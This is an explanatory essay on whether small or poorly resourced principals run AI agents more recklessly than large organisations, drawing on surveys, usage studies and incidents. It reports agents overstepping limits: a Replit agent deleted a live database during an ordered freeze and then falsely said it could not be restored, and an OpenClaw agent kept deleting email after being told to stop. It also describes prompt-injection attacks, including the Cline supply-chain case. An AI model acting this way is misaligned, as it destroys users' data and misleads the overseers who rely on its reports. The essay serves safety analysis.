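# Do small, poorly resourced users run AI agents more recklessly than large organisations?

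## The claim that careless AI delegation comes from hobbyists

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages, changing files or paying for things, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. In most current agents, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose access it uses.

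A woman who wants a restaurant table for six on Friday could ask a chatbot for suggestions and then phone one of the restaurants. If she uses an agent instead, she connects it to her calendar, email account and bank card, and it checks that she is free, writes to the restaurant and pays the deposit. She is the principal, and delegation means giving an agent a task together with the access to carry it out, as she has done. The agent's permissions are the systems, data and actions it is technically able to use. Here they go far beyond the task, because the email access it needs to write to one restaurant also lets it read ten years of her correspondence and write to her employer in her name.

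Security engineers have an old rule called least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task needs. Following it takes some trouble, such as setting up a separate email address or a card with a low limit, and many people wouldn't bother. Users won't notice the extra access unless something goes wrong. The damage then depends on the agent's reach, which is the most it could affect with the access it has, and hardly at all on how modest the task was.

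### OpenClaw

Much of the public worry about amateurs running AI agents concerns one program, OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian engineer Peter Steinberger began as a hobby project in November 2025. By the end of January it had been renamed twice, and individuals were installing it on their own computers in large numbers. When VentureBeat (2026) interviewed executives about it in February, the project had more than 160,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. Stars measure interest and are a poor guide to how many people run the program.

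*Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives a clear account of the set-up. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine or a rented server, and the user talks to it through a chat service such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It sends the instructions to a language model such as Claude and acts on the output, with access to files, commands and a web browser. It keeps a long-term memory of past conversations. It also acts unprompted, sending a morning briefing, drafting replies to new email, and watching calendars, cryptocurrency wallets or websites for changes.

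All this works best on a computer that is always on, so many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop, just to run an agent. A post of 21 February by the programmer Simon Willison, *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026), quotes the AI researcher Karpathy, who had bought a Mac mini to tinker with agents of this type. The shop assistant told him the machines were "selling like hotcakes". Karpathy liked the concept but was wary of running OpenClaw itself. His example shows that someone who tinkers with agents at home as a hobby can also be an expert.

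The risks are easiest to see in OpenClaw's "skills", add-ons that let it read files, browse or run commands. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, explained that users choose when to open a normal app, whereas the agent chooses which skills to use and chains them together. A small mistake in the permissions can therefore grow into a large one. Outsiders can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read (prompt injection). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave Goldman an example similar to the dinner booking above: an agent that visits a restaurant's reservation page while it has access to a calendar full of personal information, or that lands on the wrong page and installs a virus. VentureBeat also cited reports that nearly 20%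 of the skills in the public registry contained vulnerabilities or malicious code.

OpenClaw's developers warn in its documentation that no set-up is perfectly secure, and they advise users to "start with the smallest access that still works". By default, however, the agent runs commands on its host machine without asking first.

### The argument in three steps

Someone who finds all this less alarming than it looks could reason as follows.

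1. An agent's reach is limited to what its principal can give it.
2. The least careful principals are hobbyists, who have little to give.
3. So the most carelessly run agents can do little harm.

Delegation is "careless" here, roughly, when an agent's access outruns the checks on it. The argument is attractive because it doesn't need anybody to become more careful, as long as users who give their agents more reach also take more care. A bank that connects an agent to its payment systems has a great deal to lose and has a security department, while a student with a second-hand laptop has neither. If this pattern holds generally, wide access and weak checks rarely occur together, and the accidents that do happen are small, such as somebody losing their inbox.

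The claim about hobbyists is the one that needs testing, and it combines two claims. The first is that hobbyists take less care than other users, and the second is that they have little access to hand over. Either could be false while the other is true. Hobbyists may be careless but some may have a great deal of access, or they may have little access while large organisations are just as careless with much more. Surveys and usage data help test both claims, which matters because people tend to assume large organisations are more careful than they are.

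The first premise is safer, but it depends on what "give" means. A person can give an agent access to anything they can log in to, which may be far more than they own. A junior engineer may be able to open an employer's production servers, and a freelancer who looks after websites for thirty small shops has thirty sets of passwords. Neither is rich, so someone who judged reach by wealth would overlook them both.

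The argument's conclusion is about each carelessly run agent on its own, so the total harm could still be large. If ten thousand people install the same malicious skill, whoever wrote it holds ten thousand small permissions at once. This does not refute the argument, but it limits "little harm" to little harm per agent.

### Capability and power

The best theoretical support for the first premise comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They view AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Part of their case is that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment".

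Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to disaster. Rising capability may lead to AI systems with more and more power, and that power may lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that power has to follow. People who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they focus on the second, trying to give arbitrarily powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead try to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

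The distinction between capability and power fits agents well. Two people can connect the same model to an agent, one to sort holiday photographs and the other to run a company's payroll. Both agents have the same capability, but the payroll agent has far more power, entirely because of its permissions. A more capable model therefore does not by itself make the photo-sorting agent a danger to anyone else's payroll, provided the agent stays within its access.

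They mostly recommend controls that a security department would recognise, including least privilege, audits before and during use, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make an agent's actions reversible. They are unenthusiastic about having a person approve every action, because they think this removes the benefit of automation in most settings. They expect the person to either approve actions without properly checking them or lose out to a competitor with a less safe method.

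Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect organisations to delegate to AI carefully. They write that handing larger tasks to AI from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation", but they predict that market forces will check it, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". On their account, an organisation lets a system near consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably on less critical ones. Their discussion of risks does not claim that careless delegation comes from hobbyists. The inference that carelessness must be found among people with no business to protect would need evidence from elsewhere.

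Narayanan and Kapoor also list three ways in which the optimistic argument might fail. Competition might be so fierce that firms cut corners. A deployer might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation, as with a single agent that controls almost every consumer device and wipes the data. And a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. This last case is a particular problem for the argument because an escaped agent is no longer confined to what its deployer gave it, so the deployer's small size no longer limits the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor classify this case as misalignment (an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user) and call catastrophic versions of it speculative. They think the main defences lie outside the AI system, in hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity.

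In May 2026, replying to the writer Derek Thompson, they further qualified their reassurance by pointing out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were referring to deliberate misuse, but the same applies to an attacker who takes over a careless person's agent by prompt injection and uses permissions that somebody else set up.

### Who has welcomed hobbyists going first

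Statements close to the second premise appeared within weeks of OpenClaw's rise, most clearly in Goldman's Fortune article of 12 February 2026. Shea-Blymyer told her he was glad that hobbyists had got to OpenClaw before companies, because people would learn "a lot about the ecosystem" before any corporate use. Ben Seri, cofounder and chief technology officer of Zafran Security, which sells security services to large companies, expected those companies to be much slower to adopt such an insecure system. He thought individuals should experiment as if they were handling explosives in a chemistry lab.

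Neither man made the full argument. Shea-Blymyer argued that people learn from minor failures at home before serious ones happen at work. He did think most average users were unlikely to understand the security problems fully, which is a reason to expect carelessness from them, but he did not compare them with companies. Seri forecast the speed of adoption, and a company that adopts late may still adopt badly. Both were giving their professional judgement, without measurements, of a program less than three months old.

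Goldman also wrote, more importantly, that security experts see OpenClaw as a preview of systems that enterprises will eventually feel pressure to deploy. If so, enterprises have some time before they follow the hobbyists, and how much depends on that pressure. A survey in the same newsletter does not suggest much institutional reluctance. Ivanti, a security software company, asked 1,200 security professionals about autonomous AI, and 77% reported at least some comfort with letting such systems act without human oversight. Reporting comfort in a survey is very different from giving an AI permissions on a live system, and Ivanti sells products in this market. Still, the argument that large organisations are more careful relies on these professionals' caution, and Ivanti's own security chief thought they should be less comfortable.

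Other people close to the market doubted that hobbyist use was ever separate from the workplace. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security firm SecurityPal, told VentureBeat that companies were finding engineers who had given OpenClaw access to their devices, and that this was "happening across almost every organization". His business gains from such alarm, and he gave no count, but the claim that hobbyists bring the tool to work is plausible. Forrester's analyst described nearly installing OpenClaw, deciding that nothing in a private life justified that level of access, and then seeing dozens of uses for it at work. The analyst did not expect it in enterprises "today or tomorrow", but did expect hobbyists to bring it in with them. This is only one person's account, but it points to an incentive missing from the reassuring argument, since an agent is most useful where its user has the most access.

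Hamal also came closest to saying that small users take less care. He warned large companies that security concerns would slow adoption by enterprises, leaving them open to disruption from "the low end of the market who don't have the same concerns". In his account, careless small firms win customers by moving faster, which gives them access to more customer data. Some careless firms would then grow, and their reach would expand before anyone had made them careful.

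OpenClaw has been moving away from lone hobbyists. In May 2026 its documentation was written for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, but allowed a company to share an agent if it ran on a dedicated machine and was used only for business. By July OpenClaw described the normal case as "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other". Version 2.0, released on 30 August, added cloud sessions that several people can share.

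## When delegation to an AI agent is reckless

A lone hobbyist and a company team can run the same release of OpenClaw, so the software alone doesn't show which of them is careless. Delegation is reckless when someone gives an agent access that could cause harm out of proportion to the checks on its use. Judging this requires knowing what the agent can access, what checks apply to its actions, whether those actions can be undone, and who bears the harm if they can't.

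Access means all of the agent's permissions, including any the task doesn't need. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, lists factors that make a failure worse, including sensitive data, connections to outside systems, a wide range of tools, and the power to change data as well as read it. Standing access, meaning permissions that stay live after the task is done, lets a thief who steals the agent's password use those permissions even when the agent has no work. IMDA recommends permissions that expire with the session.

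A check is anything that can stop or catch a harmful action, such as an approval prompt, a spending cap, or a log that somebody reads. Some checks are much stronger than others. IMDA prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over telling the agent not to use it, because the agent may not follow the instruction. Approval adds little protection when the person approving can't assess the work, and some work is hard to assess. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that software can verify a mathematical proof automatically, whereas open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive supervision.

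Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting the email or flagging a database entry. The principal can make some actions reversible, by backing up files for example, but a backup can't undo the leak of a medical record.

How much checking is enough depends partly on who bears the harm. People are entitled to take some risks with their own holiday photographs, but a clinic whose agent can expose patients' notes is taking risks on behalf of patients who had no say. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study that applies the framework to one program, likewise distinguishes personal experiments from internal company use and customer-facing services, and calls for stronger safeguards in higher-risk company settings.

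No formula combines the four, and some cases will stay borderline, but a principal can still work through them task by task. The framework describes how Dayos, a company that sells an agent platform, scored each type of IT support request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, by itself. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments (releases of software to the live system). Dayos is describing its own product, so its account doesn't prove that the scheme works, but the method fits the definition well.

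### Autonomy, honest mistakes and misuse

A very autonomous agent isn't necessarily run recklessly, though people often treat it that way. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act. It gives the example of a software engineering agent set up in four ways. In one, the agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything or contact outside systems, so it has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. In another, it can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve every step. In the other two, it has either little of both or a lot of both, and with a lot of both it can write and deploy code independently.

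The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, even when its capabilities and surroundings stay the same. More autonomy means less human involvement, which removes one kind of check. Whether that is reckless depends on what other checks remain and what the agent can access.

A mistake made despite due care is not reckless. IMDA points out that some risk always remains after an organisation has taken precautions. If the Dayos agent resets the wrong person's password, nobody has been reckless, because the loss is small, the fix is easy, and a reviewer who audits a sample of its decisions every two weeks may find the cause. A principal who connects an unchecked agent to the company payroll is reckless even if every salary arrives on time that year. Recklessness depends on what the principal could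 have found out when deciding to grant access.

Lawyers usually reserve "reckless" for people who knew of a risk and took it anyway. Surveys and usage logs rarely record what a principal knew, so a definition meant for use with them has to compare the checks in place with the possible harm. Under this definition, a person who never opened the settings page can be reckless. This is consistent with the view in IMDA's OpenClaw study that users should accept the agent's risks intentionally, rather than by overlooking the default configuration.

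Deliberate misuse should be treated separately from recklessness because it can be done carefully. A fraudster may watch an agent closely and give it exactly the access that the theft requires. When an attacker hijacks someone else's agent by prompt injection, the attacker is misusing it deliberately, but the owner may also have been reckless to leave it so exposed.

### Two test cases

A hobbyist might run OpenClaw on a spare computer with a new email address and other throwaway accounts. The hobbyist has turned on auto-approve for everything, so the agent acts without asking a person before each step.

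By default, OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. On someone's main laptop, that would include access to private documents and saved passwords, but the hobbyist's setup gives it access to almost nothing. IMDA recommends this sort of isolation, with a dedicated device and accounts that exist only for the agent. The hobbyist ignores IMDA's advice to require human approval before irreversible actions and to avoid leaving an agent alone for long periods. Still, this highly autonomous delegation is not reckless, because the worst likely outcome is a ruined installation that the hobbyist can wipe, and the hobbyist bears the loss.

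A hijacked agent could still harm other people by sending spam from the throwaway address or probing other devices on the household network, and it could run up charges on the account that pays for the language model. A separate network and a spending limit would deal with much of this. The verdict also depends on the accounts staying disposable, which they may not. IMDA notes that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, so the hobbyist will be tempted to connect a real inbox. Doing so with auto-approve still on would make the delegation reckless.

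The other case is a company whose agent helps answer customer enquiries. The agent asks an employee before each step, but it has standing write access to all the customer records. The company can probably restore an overwritten address from a backup. But the access would usually let the agent read the records too, and the company can't take back anything that leaks. The harm falls first on customers, who didn't choose the arrangement.

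Nearly all the protection here depends on the approval prompt, which only covers steps the agent takes in the normal way. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can use them directly, and no employee will see a prompt. If the approval requirement is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, the agent may skip it. IMDA warns that such instructions can be bypassed or "forgotten" and wants the surrounding system to enforce approval wherever possible.

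If the prompt is the only real check, this company is delegating recklessly even though its agent has hardly any autonomy. It could fix this without making the agent ask more questions, by limiting access to one customer's record for the length of one enquiry, capping changes per hour and having a tested way to restore old versions. These measures would reduce the possible harm to a level that an employee's approval could reasonably cover. Judging recklessness by autonomy alone would give the wrong answer in both cases.

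### How well people's rules restrain an agent

The company case depends on how much protection a person's approval provides. Users can instead settle some questions in advance with a standing rule, such as never letting the agent delete anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these two approaches and automated review in an experiment on 4 and 5 August 2026. The analysis included 113 US residents without professional software backgrounds.

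Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, airport travel and wrapping-up tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals and seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond those goals. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

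People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 97 of 245 (about 40%). Those who decided every action themselves blocked about 60%, and those with automated review blocked about 54%. After adjustment, the gap between people who wrote rules and people who decided every action was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between people who wrote rules and those with automated review was smaller, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

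The participants' rules explain much of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant tried to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every "never" rule held, but there were only 16 of them. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any required action, yet 23 of the 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask" and ten chose "never".

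Some of the behaviour counted as "overreach" is fairly mild, which makes the approval rates less alarming. All 31 rule-writers who saw the request let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, as many sensible people would. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is harder to dismiss, and 17 of 29 approved that. No real money or data was at stake, so approval might work better with real accounts. It might work worse after several weeks, because a session of about eleven minutes gives little time for fatigue to build up. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample, where the gap with the approve-everything group was 25 points.

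Rule-writers approved 67% of the actions they were prompted about, against 40% for the group that decided everything, but the experiment could not show why. Rule-writers were prompted only about actions they had marked "ask", so the two sets of decisions aren't strictly comparable. People may relax once they have written some rules, though Yan did not test this. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

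Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises when it applies. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. These simulated rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The participants' "never" rules worked perfectly because Yan had set the categories by hand.

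Other research also suggests that people find permissions difficult to set. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imagined personal assistant could share in various situations, and found that they commonly granted too much or too little. The two studies suggest that the approval prompt gives the company in the second test case some protection, but much less than it needs if that is its only check. Neither study tested trained staff working on real records.

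### What experienced users do

If approval is such an unreliable check, people who switch it off may be giving up less than it seems. The best evidence on how often they do so is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and from the public API, through which other developers build Claude into their own software. In the API data, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message), so it took a random sample of 998,481 and had Claude label each one for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

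Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

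The rise in auto-approve does not show that experienced users are reckless, mainly because it does not measure what the agent can access. The figure counts a programmer who turns on auto-approve in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with a copy of the code the same as one who does so on a machine that can delete a live customer database. Software is also unusually easy to check after the fact, since people can test and compare code before releasing it. Some of the rise may come from users changing a default that never suited them. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start.

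Some evidence also links longer runs with competence. Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with Claude rating how well each user understood the task. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. The ratings measured understanding of the task rather than months of experience with the tool, and Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. With those reservations, the pattern is consistent with people delegating more because they know what to ask for.

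The interruptions are weaker evidence of care than Anthropic suggests. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may have been attempting harder work that needed more input. An interruption can't undo a message that the agent has already sent. The data are consistent with attentive supervision, but also with people mostly stepping in when the work is going badly.

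In the API sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions, and one irreversible action may matter more than thousands of routine file edits.

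Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. This drop may not mean that supervision is weakest where it is most needed, because complexity is a poor measure of possible harm. A one-line change to a payment page could cost a shop a day's sales, while writing a compiler endangers nobody. Approving every step also becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, though it could not measure experience on the API.

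Two groups of tool calls in the sample somewhat resemble the test cases. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude scored retrieving patients' medical records 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, and trading cryptocurrency autonomously 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. Even so, the scores show that riskier actions in actual traffic are not always more autonomous.

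Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, but it sells the product that such rules would slow down. In Yan's experiment, having a person decide on every action stopped more overreach than either alternative. That experiment involved 18 actions, though, and a coding agent may take hundreds in an afternoon, so both findings could be right for their own settings.

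All the usage data come from one provider, and a model labelled the traffic, which privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting directly. Long coding jobs weigh heavily in the results because each file edit counts as a separate call and software engineering makes up nearly half the sample. Tasks that only a few customers perform are left out of the grouped results, which may hide some of the most unusual deployments. The tool calls also give incomplete information about standing access, so the rest has to come from surveys of company permissions.

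The most serious gap in the evidence for the claim about hobbyists is that Anthropic did not split its results by customer size. We cannot infer size from a user's experience, because a student and a bank's engineer can both reach 750 sessions.

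## Who the principal is, and what it means to be poorly resourced

Even if Anthropic had recorded every customer's size, its data would not show which were poorly resourced. A three-person investment fund may have more money than a factory with 300 workers, and a hospital that employs thousands may have nobody who knows how to set up an AI agent safely. People who call small users reckless may be thinking of a lack of money, skill or anything worth stealing, and each would affect an agent differently.

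### Four kinds of resources

A principal's resources can be divided into four kinds. Money pays for better tools, advice and insurance. With enough staff and security skill, a principal can notice that an agent has too much access and reduce it. Assets that a principal can lose, such as savings, a licence to trade or a good name, give it a reason to be careful. Access to other people's systems and data can greatly extend an agent's reach without making the principal richer or more competent.

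Security professionals know that money is only part of the problem. Wendy Nather, who had run IT security for part of an investment bank and for the Texas Education Agency, described a "security poverty line" below which nobody can secure an organisation effectively. According to the security company Sophos, she thought that shortages of money, expertise, capability and influence push organisations below it. Capability means being able to put a control in place. An organisation that doesn't run its own network, for example, can't secure that network however much it knows or spends.

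Nather's list covers whether an organisation can protect itself, but not how much damage follows if it can't. A two-person accountancy practice may fall well below her line and still be able to open the tax records of 200 families. A retired dentist with large savings and no technical skill can put her own money at risk, but hardly anyone else's. A volunteer who maintains popular free software may have little money but excellent security skills, and can send an update to thousands of strangers' computers.

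Researchers who survey businesses usually sort them by headcount or revenue, because companies can report these easily. Headcount and revenue are fair guides to a firm's staff and money, but poor guides to its security skill and access. The accountancy practice would go into the smallest size band, alongside a café with the same number of workers, and the dentist would not be in a business survey. Even if a survey found that the smallest firms were the least careful with agents, it would not show that those agents could do little harm.

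### A venture investor's database

Jason Lemkin had money but was working without a developer. He founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025), and was an investor at the venture capital firm SaaStr Fund (TechTarget, *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*). In July 2025 he spent about 100 hours building a commercial app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want ("vibe coding").

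After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which by SaaStr's account held 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent was still technically able to change the data. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on the live records.

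The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr eventually recovered the data.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and his company's account, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database. According to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within 72 hours. Replit would give each app separate development and live databases, limit the agent to the development one by default and make restoring data easier. A company would be unlikely to change its product like this over an incident it thought was invented, so the core of the story is credible.

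A business survey would record SaaStr by its headcount or revenue, and a survey of individuals might record Lemkin as a wealthy investor. Both would miss the important fact that a person without engineering help had connected an agent to records about more than a thousand other people. This was reckless by the definition in the previous section, because the agent could write to live data and Lemkin relied on instructions to restrain it. The rollback made the possible harm smaller than he feared, but he could not have been counting on it if he didn't know about it.

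Replit bears some of the responsibility. SaaStr says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. That is a shortage of capability in Nather's sense, since no amount of Lemkin's money would have changed the design that week. He could still have kept real records out of the app until he understood how it stored them. Replit's new default suggests that a supplier can make up for some of the skill its customers lack. The other main change was a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code without altering it, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a true freeze.

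Users like Lemkin will probably become more common. SaaStr reported in *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* that it had released three AI-assisted apps in 30 days, and said that people without technical skills could now build things they never could before. Many of these people will have a business with customers and customer records before they have anyone who could check the agent's work.

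### A safety researcher's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems act as intended) at Meta's superintelligence lab, had the expertise that Lemkin lacked. Like many enthusiasts, she ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenClaw was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so.

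The agent began deleting email anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's posts about the incident, the first dated 23 February 2026. She told the agent from her phone to stop, and when it carried on she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes. Futurism reproduced parts of the exchange, in which the agent replied to one of her orders to stop that it would keep going until everything old was gone. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails.

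Yue blamed "compaction", in which the agent's software condenses the earlier part of a long session because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this step, and she said the agent lost her original instruction in the process. She was less sure that this was the whole cause, because she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed one.

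She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a "toy" inbox. Her trial was a sensible precaution, much like the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor expect of organisations. But no amount of testing on a small inbox would have revealed the fault, which appeared only with a large one. A company that tests an agent on sample records and then connects the full database could make the same mistake.

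After the deletions, the agent told Yue that it had saved a firm rule in its memory to get her approval first. This was another instruction and did not change the agent's permissions. An account that could read and label messages but not delete them would have protected her better, and she certainly had the skill to see that.

Tom's Hardware describes the inbox as Yue's personal email, so she was the principal and Meta was her employer. A survey that sorted agent users by employer size would group her with staff of the world's biggest companies, although Meta's money did not protect her email. Retellings have added to the confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Kate Crawford told the Mobile World Congress trade show that the head of AI safety at Meta had lost her "entire inbox", but Yue's own account supports a loss of hundreds of emails.

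The two cases cannot show how common such accidents are. Both became famous because of who was involved and because both people described their mistakes in public. Similar accidents involving less prominent people do not make the news. The cases do show that money and expertise do not guarantee care.

### Reach that runs through other people's computers

The harm in Yue's case was mostly limited to her own inbox. Harm from a project of any size can spread much further if other people install its software or rely on its service. Krebs on Security (2026), drawing on the security firm grith.ai, describes how this happened with Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing one. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a particular software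 package.

The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full system access and that their owners had not asked for. The attack depended on those other weaknesses as well as the sorting agent. Still, anyone judging the agent by its task would have rated it harmless, and knowing Cline's headcount would not have helped them assess the risk, because the harm came through computers that belonged to Cline's users.

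Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, is a milder example. Krebs on Security reports that its creator, Matt Schlicht, told an OpenClaw agent to build the site and wrote none of the code himself. In less than a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, though one person may register many. Other people's agents may read and act on each post, so a flaw in his project could affect the principals of those agents.

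### Agents that run on an employee's login

Inside companies, too, an individual's choices can put other people's systems at risk. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* summarises Nudge Security's 2026 report on AI adoption, which uses data from the systems of the company's customers. Nudge Security sells software for finding and controlling the AI tools that employees use. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had agents on at least two.

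Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent runs on the credentials of the employee who built it, or on a connection that a team shares. An employee typically sets this up by clicking "allow" when a tool requests access to email, files or messages. An agent that a sales manager builds in the customer database can then access whatever the manager can. The manager may earn an ordinary salary and be careless about security, but the agent can still access a large company's customer records.

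The arrangement also makes the agent hard to supervise. The company's logs list the agent's actions under the employee's name, so nobody can easily tell them from the employee's own. The agent's access may stay the same after the employee moves to another job in the company. The permissions last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool, so they are a clear case of standing access.

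Attackers have already exploited permissions of this kind. Help Net Security describes a 2025 breach at Salesloft, whose customers had connected its AI chat tool, Drift, to their own systems. The attackers stole the access tokens for those connections and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts with Salesforce, a provider of customer databases, without needing to trick an agent.

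Nudge Security's figures have limits because its customers are companies worried enough about employees' AI use to pay for monitoring, and it profits when others worry too. The article also gives no breakdown by company size, and it says agents "often" run on an employee's credentials without giving a percentage, so that claim is plausible but hard to weigh. Nudge says it finds agents through direct connections to platforms such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and through a browser extension that detects when an employee creates or views an agent elsewhere. Both methods would probably miss an agent like Yue's, running on a computer at home.

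It is hard to say who the principal is when an agent runs on borrowed credentials. The sales manager decides to create the agent and benefits from its work, but the access belongs to the company, and the company and its customers would suffer most from a leak. It makes sense to treat the company as the principal when estimating harm, but to study the manager when explaining why the agent has so few checks, since the manager may never have spoken to the security department.

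Managers and staff may also disagree about what the company allows. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that 65% of executives thought their organisation's policy on using AI was "very clear", while 57% of knowledge workers found such policies unclear, hard to find or missing. Okta sells software that controls who can log in to what, so it has an interest in reporting this gap. Even so, an executive answering a survey about the company's controls may describe a policy that the sales manager has never read.

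### Three versions of the claim

The claim that small principals are the reckless ones can be about numbers, rates or harm. It can mean that most recklessly run agents belong to small principals, that a small principal is more likely than a large one to delegate recklessly, or that small principals' agents account for most of the damage that recklessly run agents could do. People easily confuse these meanings, although any one can be true while the others are false.

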